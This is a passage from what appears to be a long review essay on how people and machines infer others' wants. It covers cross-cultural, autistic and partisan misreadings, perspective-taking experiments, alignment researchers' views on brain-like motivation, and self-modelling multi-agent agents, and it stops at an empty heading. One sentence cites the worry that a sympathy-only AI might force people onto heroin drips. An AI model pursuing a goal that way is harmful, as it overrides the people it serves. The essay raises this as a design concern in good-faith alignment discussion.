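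They also spent many years in a human community, where people answered their questions and corrected their mistakes. And the theorem about behaviour applies to them as much as to anyone else. If people inherit some assumptions about how others want things and make mistakes, a person born without pain presumably inherits them too, and only has to learn the facts about pain. So these cases provide evidence about whether a learner needs to share people's motives, but hardly any about whether it needs to share their assumptions.

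The patients who had never felt pain mostly knew what hurts and roughly how much, but they misjudged the degree when the victim showed no sign of pain. This suggests that a learner who lacks a feeling might make similar errors. Whether such an error matters depends on the decision. A doctor who has never felt pain could treat most patients well, but might give too little painkiller to one who could neither speak nor grimace.

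## When do people misread each other, and what do the errors show?

Unlike people born unable to feel pain, most people have all the usual feelings, but they differ in upbringing, politics and temperament, and they often misread each other. If people work out what others want by using their own minds to simulate the other person's, they should do worse the more the two minds differ.

Suppose an observer guesses how much a neighbour values privacy on a scale from 0 to 10. She starts from her own value, s, and corrects for some share, c, of the real difference between herself and the neighbour, whose true value is t. Then

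error = (1 − c) × |t − s|

Suppose a person values privacy at 8 and her neighbour values it at 4. If she starts from her own value and corrects for half the difference, she will guess 6 and be wrong by 2 points. If the neighbour valued it at 7, she would be wrong by only half a point.

A rival explanation is that people misread each other because they know too little. On this account, an observer starts by assuming that her neighbour has the average value of the people she has met, so s becomes that average, and c grows as she learns about the neighbour. Her error disappears with enough information, however unusual the neighbour is.

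The two explanations are hard to separate because people mostly meet people like themselves. Both predict that villagers will read a fellow villager better than they read a foreigner. Studying groups that are alike but badly informed about each other is a better test, as are experiments that give people more information or ask them to imagine harder.

### People from other cultures

In 1984 the psychologist Joan Miller compared how Americans and Hindus in India explained other people's behaviour. American adults tended to cite the person's character, and Indian adults the circumstances. An American might conclude that the dieter is weak-willed, for example, and an Indian that anyone left alone with a cake would eat it. Young children in the two countries differed much less, and the gap widened with age, which suggests that people learn this part of how they interpret others.

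Psychologists have argued for decades over whether people everywhere recognise the same emotions in faces. Paul Ekman's studies around 1970 suggested that people in remote parts of New Guinea matched posed expressions to emotions much as Americans did. In 2014 Maria Gendron and her colleagues asked Himba people in Namibia to sort photographs of such faces into piles, and the piles did not follow the supposedly universal categories. A 2002 review by Hillary Elfenbein and Nalini Ambady supports an intermediate view, since it found that people recognised emotions from other cultures better than chance, but not as well as those from their own group.

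Elfenbein and Ambady also found that this advantage was smaller between groups that had more contact, and that majorities read minorities less well than minorities read majorities. The difference between two groups is the same in both directions, so it cannot by itself explain why one group reads the other better. Unequal knowledge can explain it, because a minority usually sees far more of the majority than the majority sees of it.

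People may also read an action correctly but disagree about how much the reasons for it matter. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, told stories to 322 people in eight traditional small-scale societies and two Western ones. In one story, a man takes somebody else's bag from a market, either on purpose or because he mistakes it for his own. In others, a man poisons a well, hits someone or eats forbidden food. Across all the societies, the odds of a judgment one point harsher on a five-point scale were about 5 times as high when the man acted on purpose or with a motive. They were 20 times as high for theft and 1.5 times as high for eating forbidden food. Intention mattered most in the two Western societies. Among the Himba and on the Fijian island of Yasawa, it made no significant difference overall.

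Clark Barrett, who led the study, later argued against concluding that some societies ignore what goes on in people's minds. In *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, Barrett and Saxe (2021) point out that every society in the study excused some harms because of the reasons behind them, such as self-defence. The weight people gave to intention depended on the offence about as much as on the society. People who rely on scarce water, for example, may blame anyone who puts a substance in the well, whatever he believed about it. Americans also tend to ignore intention when someone breaks a speed limit.

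In *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, Astuti and Bloch (2015) found that people in Madagascar expect incest to bring catastrophe even if the couple did not know they were related. Yet the same people readily distinguish a neighbour who breaks a bucket by accident from one who does it deliberately. The Ku Waru of highland Papua New Guinea hold that nobody can know another person's mind, but Barrett and Saxe note that Ku Waru parents and children mention lying and deceit much more often than North American families do. They seem to distrust what others say they think, which requires some interest in what others really think.

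These judgments about blame are therefore poor evidence that anyone misread the culprit. An outsider is more likely to misread the Yasawans. An American who assumed that Yasawans forgive honest mistakes as readily as people in Los Angeles do could badly misjudge what matters to Yasawans, but could correct the error by learning the local rule.

### Autistic and non-autistic people

Doctors diagnose autism partly by difficulties in social communication, and psychologists long assumed that these difficulties came from how autistic people read others. In 2012 the sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, argued that non-autistic people also misunderstand autistic people, because the two groups experience the world and express themselves differently. He called this mutual failure the *double empathy problem*. If he is right, the errors come from a mismatch between two people, as the simulation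 account predicts, and not from a defect in one of them.

In 2016, Elizabeth Sheppard and her colleagues tested how well non-autistic people read autistic people, a question that had been neglected. They filmed autistic and non-autistic people reacting to one of four events, such as hearing a joke, and asked non-autistic viewers which event each person had experienced. The viewers did better with the non-autistic people. Other viewers rated the two groups' reactions as equally expressive for three of the four events, so the gap was not due to autistic people showing less.

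Those viewers might have done worse because their minds were different or because they had met few autistic people. Studies of movement favour the first explanation. *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* (Crompton, Foster and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that non-autistic observers predict the actions of non-autistic people better than those of autistic people, while autistic observers do the opposite. Most autistic people have spent their lives among non-autistic people, so if familiarity mattered most, they should predict non-autistic movements at least as well as autistic ones. Since they don't, they are probably drawing on how they move themselves.

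In 2020, Catherine Crompton and colleagues studied communication with a version of the game of telephone. A researcher told a story to the first person in a chain, who retold it to the second, and so on. The 72 adults formed three chains of autistic people, three of non-autistic people and three in which the two alternated, with eight people in each chain. The autistic chains kept as many details as the non-autistic ones, and the mixed chains lost them faster. Many people have cited this result as evidence for the double empathy problem, but it rests on three chains of each kind.

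The 2025 study repeated the earlier study with 311 adults at three universities in Britain and the United States. The researchers used chains of six, added a factual passage to the fictional story, and registered their predictions in advance.

| Result in 2020 | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Autistic chains passed on information as well as non-autistic chains | Held overall, although autistic chains lost details of the fictional story slightly faster |
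| Mixed chains lost information faster | Did not hold, for either the story or the factual passage |
| People felt more rapport with their own kind than in mixed chains | Held for non-autistic people only; rapport in autistic chains was about the same as in mixed ones |

The data were evidence against the second result. They were about 8 times more likely for the story, and 125 times more likely for the factual passage, if the type of chain made no difference than if it did. Crompton and colleagues suggest that the new sample was more varied, so differences in age, gender or background may have hidden the effect of autism. They also suggest that the participants, who were younger than those in 2020, may have hidden their autistic traits more.

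Repeating a story is also a different skill from working out what the storyteller wants. The larger study seriously weakens the claim that autistic and non-autistic people exchange information badly, but it does not affect Sheppard's finding about reading reactions. Listeners did feel more rapport when the researchers had told them whether the other people in their chain were autistic.

### Political opponents

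Democrats and Republicans in the United States misjudge each other even though they speak the same language, watch many of the same films and have the same kinds of brain. In *Exaggerated meta-perceptions predict intergroup hostility between American political partisans*, Moore-Berg, Ankori-Karlinsky and colleagues (2020) asked members of both parties how much they disliked and dehumanised the other side, and how much they thought the other side disliked and dehumanised them. Their samples included a nationally representative one of 1,056 people. Each side thought the other was about twice as hostile as it was. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Democrats and Republicans Dislike Each Other Far Less Than Most Believe*, at least 70 per cent of each party overestimated the other's hostility.

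Moore-Berg and colleagues found that the two parties disliked each other equally, so projection does not explain this error. A Democrat who assumed that Republicans disliked Democrats as much as she disliked Republicans would, on average, have been close to the truth. The partisans instead overestimated how much their opponents differed from them. *Illusory interparty disagreement* (2024) describes a similar mistake about censorship. Partisans largely agreed on which hate speech to censor, but each side overestimated how much the other's priorities differed from its own.

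The size of the error depends on when and how researchers measure it. *Why partisans feel hated* (Lees, Cikara and Druckman, 2024) used a survey that asked the same Americans, before and after the 2020 election, to rate the parties from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) and to guess how the other side would rate theirs. Before the election, 59 per cent of the guesses were too pessimistic, but the average guess was about right. Afterwards, 67 per cent were too pessimistic, and so was the average. Actual ratings had warmed by about three points, while the guesses had become about one point colder. People had evidently not noticed the change, so their error came from a lack of information.

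Partisans also get plain facts about each other wrong. In one survey, people guessed that 32 per cent of Democrats were gay, lesbian or bisexual, when 6 per cent were, and that 38 per cent of Republicans earned over $250,000 a year, when 2.2 per cent did. *Partisan animosity through the lens of blame* reports that correcting such beliefs reduced hostility, and that accurate figures about the other side's attitudes reduced dehumanisation and support for political violence. *Intergroup Meta-Respect Perceptions in a Context of Conflict* describes a similar effect between Jews and Arabs. In its studies, large majorities of both groups opposed violence, but each group underestimated the other's opposition. Showing Jewish and Arab citizens of Israel how strongly the other group opposed violence increased their own opposition.

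Some of these errors are about what opponents want and others about how well they think. *People See Political Opponents as More Stupid Than Evil* found that Democrats and Republicans each consider the other side more unintelligent than immoral. In the terms used for the dieter, they blame the planner more than the reward function. But they also get the reward function wrong. According to Neuroscience News' *Overestimation of Opponents’ Immorality Fuels Political Divide*, Curtis Puryear and colleagues found that members of both parties overestimate how many of their opponents approve of theft or cruelty to animals.

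### Relatives making medical decisions

People can misread even those closest to them, whom they resemble and know well. When a patient cannot communicate, doctors often ask a relative, or someone the patient has named, to choose the treatment the patient would have chosen. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz et al., 2006) reviewed 16 studies in which researchers put hypothetical cases to patients and their surrogates separately and compared the answers. Across 2,595 pairs and 151 cases, the surrogates predicted the patients' choices correctly 68 per cent of the time.

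Surrogates whom the patients had chosen did no better than others. More surprisingly, neither did those who had discussed the patient's wishes beforehand. Those discussions should have helped if the errors came from a lack of information.

### Imagining and asking

*Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) gives a possible reason why it didn't. Its 25 experiments tested whether people read others better after trying to see things from the other person's point of view. The tasks included recognising emotions from faces and postures, telling real smiles from fake ones, spotting lies, and guessing which activities a spouse would enjoy. When the researchers described eight of these tasks to 336 online workers, about two thirds expected that imagining the other person's perspective would help.

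Across the 25 experiments, people told to imagine themselves in the other person's shoes were slightly less accurate (by 0.23 standard deviations) than people left to their own methods. In some experiments the instruction made them rely less on their own point of view, but what they used instead was no better. When other participants were told to rely on their own preferences, their predictions became more self-centred but not significantly less accurate.

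In the last experiment, 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average came to the laboratory. One partner predicted how strongly the other would agree with 20 opinion statements, on a seven-point scale. Some predictors first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were the partner. Others first spent five minutes asking their partner about half or all of the statements.

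| What the predictor did first | Average error, in points | Exactly right, out of 20 | Thought they had exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used whatever method they liked | 1.46 | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined a day as the partner | 1.71 | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about the even-numbered statements | 1.15 | 7.4 | 14.5 |
| Asked about the odd-numbered statements | 1.21 | 6.4 | 13.5 |
| Asked about all the statements | 0.88 | 8.6 | 14.8 |

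Asking made predictors more accurate than those who had used their own methods, but only on the statements the couple had discussed. The statements were chosen to be unrelated, so knowing a partner's view on one gave little help with the others. Medical decisions may be similar. A daughter can't tell from her father's remark that he never wants to be "a vegetable" whether he would accept antibiotics for pneumonia after a moderate stroke. Earlier discussions may have failed to help surrogates because they were too general for the decision.

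People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Those who had asked about every statement rated themselves no more confident than those who had asked nothing. All five groups thought they had got at least 12 answers exactly right, but all averaged fewer than nine. Someone who has misread a spouse therefore has little reason to suspect it or to ask.

These results do not show that simulation is useless. Eyal and colleagues point out that the comparison groups were also trying to work out what the other person thought, and may well have used simulation without being told to. The instruction could not supply facts that the predictor lacked. Eyal and colleagues also describe an experiment by other researchers in which people guessed how someone felt about a series of pictures. Those who saw the pictures did much better than those who watched the person's face. Seeing a picture gives observers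 their own reaction to go by, which helps only because people react to pictures in similar ways.

Asking was also bound to do well in the couples experiment, because the researchers scored each guess against what the partner reported minutes later. If a dieter says "I really don't want any", a friend who asked and repeated that answer would be scored as correct, even if the dieter does want some. Eyal and colleagues accept that people may lie or not know their own minds. The surrogate studies have the same limit, since they compare a guess with the patient's stated choice, which may not match what the patient values.

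### The same machinery, different answers

Overall, ignorance explains the errors better than a simple rule that accuracy falls as minds differ. Partisans with similar minds made large mistakes about each other, which accurate figures reduced, and couples understood each other better after asking about their partner's views but not after imagining them. The evidence for similarity is narrower and comes mainly from the prediction of movements and the advantage of sharing someone's situation. The own-group advantage in recognising emotions could fit either explanation, but contact between groups reduces it, which favours ignorance.

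However, these studies only compare human beings with each other. Even badly informed partisans know that their opponents feel pain, love their children and dislike being cheated, and the studies don't test this. Like the cases of missing feelings, the studies can't show how much this shared background depends on having a human mind.

The errors do show that people's evolved mental equipment does not determine which answer they will give. Miller's Americans and Indians had similar equipment, which Armstrong credits for people's agreement, yet they came to explain behaviour differently as they grew up. Apperly, Devine and Butterfill (2026) offer an explanation in *Mindreading as asynchronous coordination*. They too think that people need background assumptions to interpret each other, and they argue that people align these assumptions over years of dealing with one another. They compare this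 to learning what counts as funny or rude in a particular group.

When someone's preferences contradict each other, an observer must decide which one is real and which is a mistake. Apperly and colleagues think the choice will depend on practical matters such as the observer's culture, because rationality alone cannot settle it. In the dieter's case, for example, two observers with the same capacity for temptation and regret could reach opposite verdicts, without either misusing that capacity, if one came from a family that sees eating alone as a guilty secret and the other from a family that sees it as a treat.

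Apperly and colleagues argue that good mind-reading is partly about attributing thoughts that other people would accept as plausible. One objection is that partisans often agree with their own side about what the other side is like, and are wrong. The account can answer this because the people whose agreement counts include the person being described, and most Republicans would reject what Democrats believe about them. But then the standard depends on hearing from that person, and partisans seldom hear from the other side.

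A human-like machine would therefore still have to learn its particular assumptions from experience. It would excuse most honest mistakes if it learned in Los Angeles and fewer if it learned on Yasawa. Both versions would be human-like, so a designer who wanted only a human-like machine would have no reason to prefer one to the other. A language model trained mostly on the writing of a few cultures would likewise learn the assumptions of those cultures.

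## Would a machine need brain-like motivation to learn what people want?

A child raised on Yasawa learns to judge honest mistakes as other Yasawans do. A dog raised in the same house does not, so the child must start with something the dog lacks. Some AI researchers think a machine would need part of this too. They disagree about which part, and about whether the machine would need it to understand people, to care about them, or only to learn about them faster.

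### Raising a machine like a child

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to warn about superintelligent AI, had often heard people suggest making an AI kind by giving it kind parents. In *Detached Lever Fallacy* (2008), he compares this to a television story in which the heroes capture an alien ship that can pass through asteroids, pry off the lever that controls this ability, and use it to give their own ship the same ability. A real lever would do nothing without the machinery behind it. Similarly, sending a lizard to college would not educate it, and Yudkowsky argues that kind parents affect children only because evolution gave children brains that respond to kindness.

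He supports this with a rule from evolutionary biology. An animal that grows a thick coat only in cold weather needs everything that a permanently furry animal needs, plus a way to sense cold and a link from that sense to the coat. A conditional response therefore takes more design than an unconditional one. By the same reasoning, he argues, a happy childhood wouldn't change the goal of an AI that only wanted to make paperclips, and programmers who can't build an AI that is kind regardless of its upbringing have no hope of building one that becomes kind because of it.

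Responding to more conditions doesn't always take a more complex design. A program that multiplies any two numbers is shorter than one that multiplies any two numbers except 6 and 13. A general learner might similarly pick up the rules of Yasawa or Los Angeles without a designer preparing it for either. It would then know what people there approve of, but Yudkowsky is writing about how a machine comes to have good goals of its own. Even for that, he doesn't recommend copying the human machinery. Children test limits and resent low status, and he thinks it would be foolish to build an AI that did the same when it could simply ask.

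In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses copying the way humans acquire values, which he calls *value accretion*. His example is love for another person, which involves the concepts of a person and of well-being. Genes don't contain these concepts, but they build a brain that forms them over years of experience. The brain also forms concepts of things like corkscrews, and some inherited mechanism leads people to care about other people's well-being and not about corkscrews. Bostrom doubts that engineers could copy this mechanism, because it took evolution a long time to produce and probably suits only human brains. It might work in a detailed computer copy of a brain, but anyone who could make one could more easily copy an adult who already had human values.

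### Mammalian drives as a starting point

Sarma and Hay (2016) propose a more modest use of biology in *Mammalian Value Systems*. They suggest that an AI learning human values by watching people could start from the seven emotional systems that, according to Jaak Panksepp and Lucy Biven, all mammals share: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. Sarma and Hay see human values as a combination of these mammalian values, human thinking, and several thousand years of culture. An AI that started from the seven systems might need fewer examples to learn the rest, and so might do less harm while learning.

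Better starting assumptions can greatly reduce the number of observations a machine needs. Suppose it considers 1,000 accounts of what somebody wants equally likely, and each observation is twice as likely under the true account as under any other. The machine needs 15 observations to be 95 per cent sure which account is true. If knowledge of mammals cuts the list to ten, it needs eight. But observations can't distinguish between accounts that predict the same behaviour, as the kind friend's and the cynic's do, so the machine can only choose between them using its starting assumptions.

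The seven systems would not help much with the dieter. The friend and the cynic can agree that the dieter seeks food and fears rejection. They disagree about how much the wish to be thin should count, and that wish comes largely from culture. Sarma, Safron and Hay (2018), in *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*, add a layer of specifically human rewards, such as belonging to a group, telling stories and giving gifts, but the AI would still have to learn by observation the products of culture and deliberation. They also say that a key obstacle is doubt about whether findings in biology and psychology replicate.

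These are arguments about efficiency, although Sarma and Hay say in passing that a design with important features of the human mind is "perhaps even necessary". They sometimes write as if the AI itself would start with mammalian goals, but their argument that the AI would need fewer examples requires only that it expect such goals in people. An engineer could give a machine the fact that mammals grieve when they lose their companions, and the machine could use it without being able to grieve.

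### How Byrnes explains social feelings

Steven Byrnes has given the most detailed account of what the inherited mechanism in Bostrom's example might be. He divides the brain by where its contents come from. The *learning subsystem*, mainly the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, starts out knowing nothing in particular and learns throughout life. The *steering subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists of circuits that the genes specify. For example, one group of cells in the hypothalamus seems to respond to undernourishment by producing hunger, making food rewarding, slowing growth, and reducing fertility and sensitivity to pain. As Asterisk summarises it, a learning machine can learn almost anything, and in the brain the steering subsystem determines what it has to learn.

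This division creates what Byrnes calls the *symbol grounding problem*. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, an acquaintance called Rita makes a remark about politics that implies she thinks he is stupid. He believes such remarks hurt because people inherit a drive to feel liked and admired. But he learned about Rita, politics and implied meanings during his life, and his genes did not determine which cells would represent them, so they could not have wired those cells to the drive. The steering subsystem therefore needs some other way to detect that Rita thinks badly of him.

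His solution relies on parts of the learning subsystem that predict the steering subsystem's reactions. Over a lifetime, one of these predictors learns to signal a cringe when the cortex represents "my stomach is getting punched". The pattern for "his stomach is getting punched" partly overlaps with it, so watching another man take a punch produces a weaker cringe signal. Byrnes calls this a *transient empathetic simulation*. It gives the steering subsystem a rough indication of what someone else is feeling, in the form of a reaction the subsystem already has circuits for.

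A simplified example shows why this signal might not last. Suppose the predictor adds 0.5 for "a stomach is getting punched" and another 0.5 for "it is mine". A punch to the observer's own stomach scores 1, and a punch to another man's scores 0.5. But the observer's stomach doesn't hurt when the other man is punched, so ordinary learning would treat the 0.5 as a mistake and attach −0.5 to "it is his". The other man's punch would then score 0, and the observer would stop cringing at it. Byrnes therefore supposes that the steering subsystem withholds the correction whenever it can tell that the feeling belongs to someone else.

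*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) suggests how the brain could distinguish an observer's own feelings from those they attribute to someone else. Inherited detectors respond to faces, voices and other signs of a person, and briefly turn the observer's attention away from their own body. Any feeling the cortex represents then is probably one the observer attributes to the other person. Suppose that person is the observer's tyrannical boss, Zoe. One predictor learns from what the observer sees, and signals stress when Zoe approaches because conversations with her go badly. Another learns only while the observer attends to their own bodily feelings. It links the idea of stress to actual stress, so it responds when Zoe herself seems stressed.

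Zoe's pleasure then feels good to the observer if the brain currently classes her as a friend, and bad if it classes her as an enemy. Byrnes is very confident about the two subsystems and fairly confident about how the brain reads out other people's feelings, but he calls his proposed circuits for particular instincts speculative and "oversimplified at best".

### Knowing a feeling and caring about it

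In Byrnes's account, the observer recognises Zoe's stress before the steering subsystem reacts to it. He says that the simulation may be only a learned association between what the observer sees and a concept related to feeling, and that the observer need not take Zoe's perspective. The 2026 preprint of the same work similarly starts from a brain state that represents someone insulting the observer, and examines how that state triggers an innate reaction. The theory mainly explains why people care about what they have recognised.

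On this account, the observer's own feelings do play a part. The predictor that responds to Zoe's stress learned from the observer's own stress, so someone who had never felt stress would have no such predictor. They might still know that Zoe was stressed, but knowing this would not move them in the usual way. The patients born unable to feel pain roughly fit this description. They knew that a dentist's drill hurts but found films of accidents less upsetting than other people did.

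Byrnes's dispute with Beren Millidge is also about caring, specifically whether recognising another person's happiness is enough to make it welcome. In 2023 Millidge argued that another person's happiness might seem rewarding by default because the brain cannot experience the reward of every possible situation, so it learns to estimate rewards and gives similar situations similar estimates. Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that a child who likes tofu may be drawn to feta because it looks similar, but only until the first bite. He argues that the brain would learn just as quickly that someone else's meal doesn't fill one's own stomach, though he accepts that the two situations would still share concepts.

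In 2025 he named two of the rewards that he thinks people inherit. *Social drives 1* introduces Sympathy Reward, which makes a friend's happiness feel good and a friend's suffering feel bad. *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* describes Approval Reward, which makes people want others to like what they are doing and is strongest when two people are paying attention to each other.

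*Reward Function Design*, from December 2025, explains why the first of these would not fade when the friend is out of sight. Somebody who sees a large spider and closes their eyes ought to stay frightened. If the brain issued a penalty only for visible spiders, people would learn to deal with spiders by closing their eyes. The brain must therefore also issue the penalty when someone thinks there is a spider nearby. Byrnes calls this "upstream" generalisation because it happens before the brain issues the reward, and he thinks sympathy for absent friends works the same way.

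By 2026 he was asking which of these rewards to give a machine. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* treats human instincts as a starting point for designing a "brain-like" AI, one that learns and chooses by methods like the brain's. He worries about giving a machine sympathy alone, because a powerful machine that wanted only to maximise pleasure might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips. He would balance sympathy with something like Approval Reward, and leave out bloodlust, status-seeking and teenage angst. So he does not want to copy human motivation exactly. Joe Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that safe motives need not be especially human-like.

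Byrnes does make one strong claim about necessity, that no motive can come from prediction alone. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, he gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program that learns from rewards. If its programmers set every reward to zero, it would make random moves forever and never start to pursue justice. He also appeals to Hume's argument that an "ought" cannot be derived from an "is", saying that the cortex learns only what is.

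Armstrong and Mindermann apply Hume's argument to the person under observation, while Byrnes applies it to the learner, which does not acquire wants by making predictions. Neither argument shows that a learner needs wants of its own to discover somebody else's, though someone who confuses the two might conclude that it does. That Rita despises Byrnes, for example, is a fact about the world that he has to learn, whatever he wants himself.

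### Simple rewards and good predictions

In *The shard theory of human values* (2022), Alex Turner and Quintin Pope propose that human values require much less inherited machinery. In their account, the brain's built-in rewards are simple, such as a reward for tasting sugar. When a baby happens to grab a pouch of juice and tastes sugar, the brain strengthens the thoughts and movements that led to the taste. Repetition produces a *shard*, a learned influence on decisions that pushes the child towards juice when it seems available. An adult's values are a large collection of shards, each active in the kinds of situation that formed it. This would explain why people who would rush to save a child drowning in front of them seldom think about children dying far away.

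If Turner and Pope are right, a machine could acquire values from simple rewards and suitable experiences, without a copy of human social instincts. The difficulty is that no sense organ can detect a friend's grief the way a tongue detects sugar. Byrnes proposes circuits to solve this problem. Both theories hold that the cortex learns from scratch, but they differ over how much specialised machinery people need to care about each other.

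Their shared starting point, a blank cortex, creates a problem for Armstrong, who thinks evolution supplied the assumptions people use to interpret one another. If the cortex starts blank, evolution could not have given people the belief that dieters usually want to be thinner, because no gene could identify the cells that would later represent dieters. People could inherit only cruder things, such as an interest in faces and a dislike of effort, and would have to learn the rest. This fits the evidence from infants and Nicaraguan signers fairly well. But many evolutionary psychologists, including Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, think evolution gave the cortex a good deal of specialised structure.

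Another reply to the claim that a machine would need brain-like motivation is that a good enough predictor of people will come to understand their feelings anyway. Feelings cause much of what people do, so the predictor needs something to stand in for them. A program that has to predict what a widow will write in her diary at Christmas will do better if it has learned how grief changes over a year. *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* suggests that AIs have to simulate people better in order to follow instructions better, so their understanding of people would improve along with their ability. The essay also suggests that simulating other people gives us a weak wish to fulfil their preferences. Byrnes would not expect this wish to arise by default, since a kidnapper can imagine his victim's point of view in order to capture her.

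The theorem limits this reply, since a program could predict every word in the widow's diary without determining whether she wants company or to be left alone. But a program that has read what people write about one another could learn which answer most of them would give, as a child can by listening to adults. Byrnes's theory doesn't rule this out. He thinks that language models owe most of their abilities to imitating people, and that they are too different from brain-like AI for findings about one to carry over to the other.

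### Is the human reward function the right target?

If people learn by reinforcement, their brains contain a reward function, and an engineer who copied it might seem to have found out what people want without having to interpret their behaviour. In *AI Alignment and Human Reward* (2021), the philosopher Patrick Butlin asks whether an AI should promote these reward functions, since people also value things through their desires and preferences. He finds some reason to think that an AI aligned with the reward functions would help people lead good lives, but also considerable uncertainty, because researchers have not resolved the relevant questions about human psychology.

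Addiction shows why it matters whether a machine learns a person's reward function or their values. *Reward Function Design* notes that many people avoid addictive drugs because they don't want to become addicted, although their reward function would favour taking them. Some alcoholics take disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, which in effect changes their reward function to match what they want. Similarly, a machine that treated a dieter's reward function as their values would conclude that the dieter really valued the cake. A machine with an exact copy of human drives would be drawn to the cake, but would still have to work out whether the dieter valued the cake or the diet.

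### The argument for necessity

Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Byrnes, and Sarma and Hay do not argue that a machine without human-like drives could never work out what people want. A good argument for that conclusion can still draw on their work and on Armstrong and Mindermann's:

1. A person's behaviour fits many different sets of wants, so a learner needs interpretive assumptions to choose among them.
2. The assumptions people use include some about how wanting works from the inside, such as how strong an urge feels, how shame restrains it, and which of two wants a person will stand by afterwards.
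3. A learner can acquire these assumptions only if it has wants and feelings of its own.
4. A system that only learns to predict has no wants or feelings, so something like the steering subsystem must supply them.
5. A learner whose wants were very different from people's would acquire the wrong assumptions, so its drives must resemble human ones.

A machine would therefore need brain-like motivation to learn what people want.

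The theorem establishes the first premise for a learner that sees only behaviour. The second premise is plausible, since people who disagree about the dieter often disagree about these things. Byrnes gives good reasons for the part of the fourth premise about wants, although a system trained to predict people might develop a working imitation of their feelings. The fifth premise follows fairly naturally from the third, because a learner that could rely only on its own wants would assume everyone else shared them, as some artificial agents are designed to do.

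The third premise most needs evidence. The placebo experiments and the thirsty gym-goers suggest that people do use their own feelings to judge other people's, but not that they have to. The Nicaraguan signers and people born blind show how much people can learn through language, but they all had wants and feelings of their own.

The best defence of the third premise extends what Yudkowsky says about the word "apple". Typing the word into a database gives a program none of what people know about apples, because the word works by triggering machinery its reader already has. Perhaps "tempted" works the same way and means little to a reader who has never been tempted. But Yudkowsky required only suitable machinery behind the word, and he saw no reason why silicon could not provide it. People born blind have never seen red, yet the machinery they have behind the word "red" supports many correct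 judgments about red things.

To test the third premise, researchers would need a learner that has no drives like ours but has read a great deal about people. They could ask it about wants that people often describe and wants that people seldom put into words. The patients who had never felt pain did worst when the victim neither cried out nor grimaced, so the learner might likewise do worst on wants that people seldom describe. If it did, its lack of feelings would be a likely cause, though a shortage of information would also explain the result. If it did as well as people on both kinds, the premise would be false.

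## What happens when an artificial agent models others with its own reward function?

Engineers have built agents that infer what others want by using themselves as a model. These agents learn by reinforcement, and their rewards are numbers, such as +1 for picking up a coin, that have little in common with hunger or shame. Because a program keeps its planner separate from its reward function, its designers can choose which to reuse for modeling others. An agent that reuses only its planner infers what others want from their actions, assuming that they plan as it does. An agent that also reuses its reward function assumes that others want whatever it would want in their place.

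### Apples and pears

Suppose a helper values apples at 1 and pears at 0, and has to pick ten pieces of fruit for a neighbour who values pears at 1 and apples at 0. Ten pears would be worth 10 to the neighbour. If the helper assumes the neighbour shares its reward function, it picks ten apples, which are worth nothing to the neighbour. Tossing a coin for each piece would do better, with an average value of 5. Seeing the neighbour eat pears would not change the helper's picks, because it never treats the neighbour's choices as evidence of what the neighbour values.

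A helper that reuses only its planner starts by watching the neighbour. Suppose it follows the noisy rationality formula with β = 2, so it takes its preferred fruit about 88 per cent of the time, and it assumes the neighbour does the same. It starts out thinking the neighbour is equally likely to prefer either fruit. If the neighbour takes a pear, Bayes's rule gives an 88 per cent probability that the neighbour prefers pears. After three pears in a row, the probability is 99.8 per cent, and the helper picks ten pears.

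| How the helper chooses | What the neighbour takes first | What the helper picks | Worth to the neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuses its reward function | Makes no difference | Ten apples | 0 |
| Tosses a coin for each piece | Makes no difference | About five of each | 5 on average |
| Reuses only its planner | Three pears | Ten pears | 10 |
| Reuses only its planner | Three apples, politely leaving the pears for others | Ten apples | 0 |

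The helper misreads the polite neighbour because its own planner does not account for politeness. Using one's own planner to interpret someone else is therefore still an assumption, and it works only if the two planners are alike.

A helper can also use its own tastes as a first guess. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) proposes that a machine's model of another agent should begin as a simulation of itself and change as evidence comes in. If a helper that prefers apples starts out 90 per cent sure that its neighbour does too, it will still pick apples for the neighbour after seeing them take one pear, but will switch to pears after two.

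### An agent that reuses its planner

Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built an early agent that reuses only its planner. Each player in their games has a goal that the other player cannot see, such as a colour of coin to collect. An agent's neural network takes in the state of the game, the agent's own goal and a guess at the other player's goal, and gives a probability for each possible move. The guess starts out evenly spread over all the goals in the game. The agent then repeats these steps:

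1. It runs the network with its own goal and its current guess, and makes a move.
2. It watches the other player's move.
3. It runs the same network from the other player's position, with the guess in the place where its own goal normally goes.
4. It adjusts the guess, typically ten times, to make the move it saw more probable. The network itself stays the same until the end of the game, when it learns from the reward.

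In one game, two players share a grid with four coins in each of three colours. Their joint score rises with the square of the number of coins they collect in each player's colour, and falls with the square of the number in the third colour. Raileanu and colleagues compared their self-modelling agent with three others: one with no model of the partner, one that also learned to predict the partner's moves, and one that used a separate network to predict them. The two agents that predicted moves got about half of them right, but collected the partner's colour no more often than the harmful third colour. The self-modelling agent collected clearly more of the partner's colour than of the third, although it still favoured its own. An agent that was told its partner's colour collected both useful colours equally.

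In a second game, two players compete for scarce ingredients. The self-modelling agent won about 75 to 80 per cent of its games against the three rivals, but lost heavily to an agent that knew its opponent's recipe. In a third game, one player must stand on a switch to hold a door open for the other. The self-modelling agent's lead was smaller here, because an agent has to learn both roles before its own network can predict a partner in either. Across the three games, the self-modelling agent identified the other player's goal correctly in roughly 60 to 80 per cent of episodes.

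### An agent that reuses its reward function

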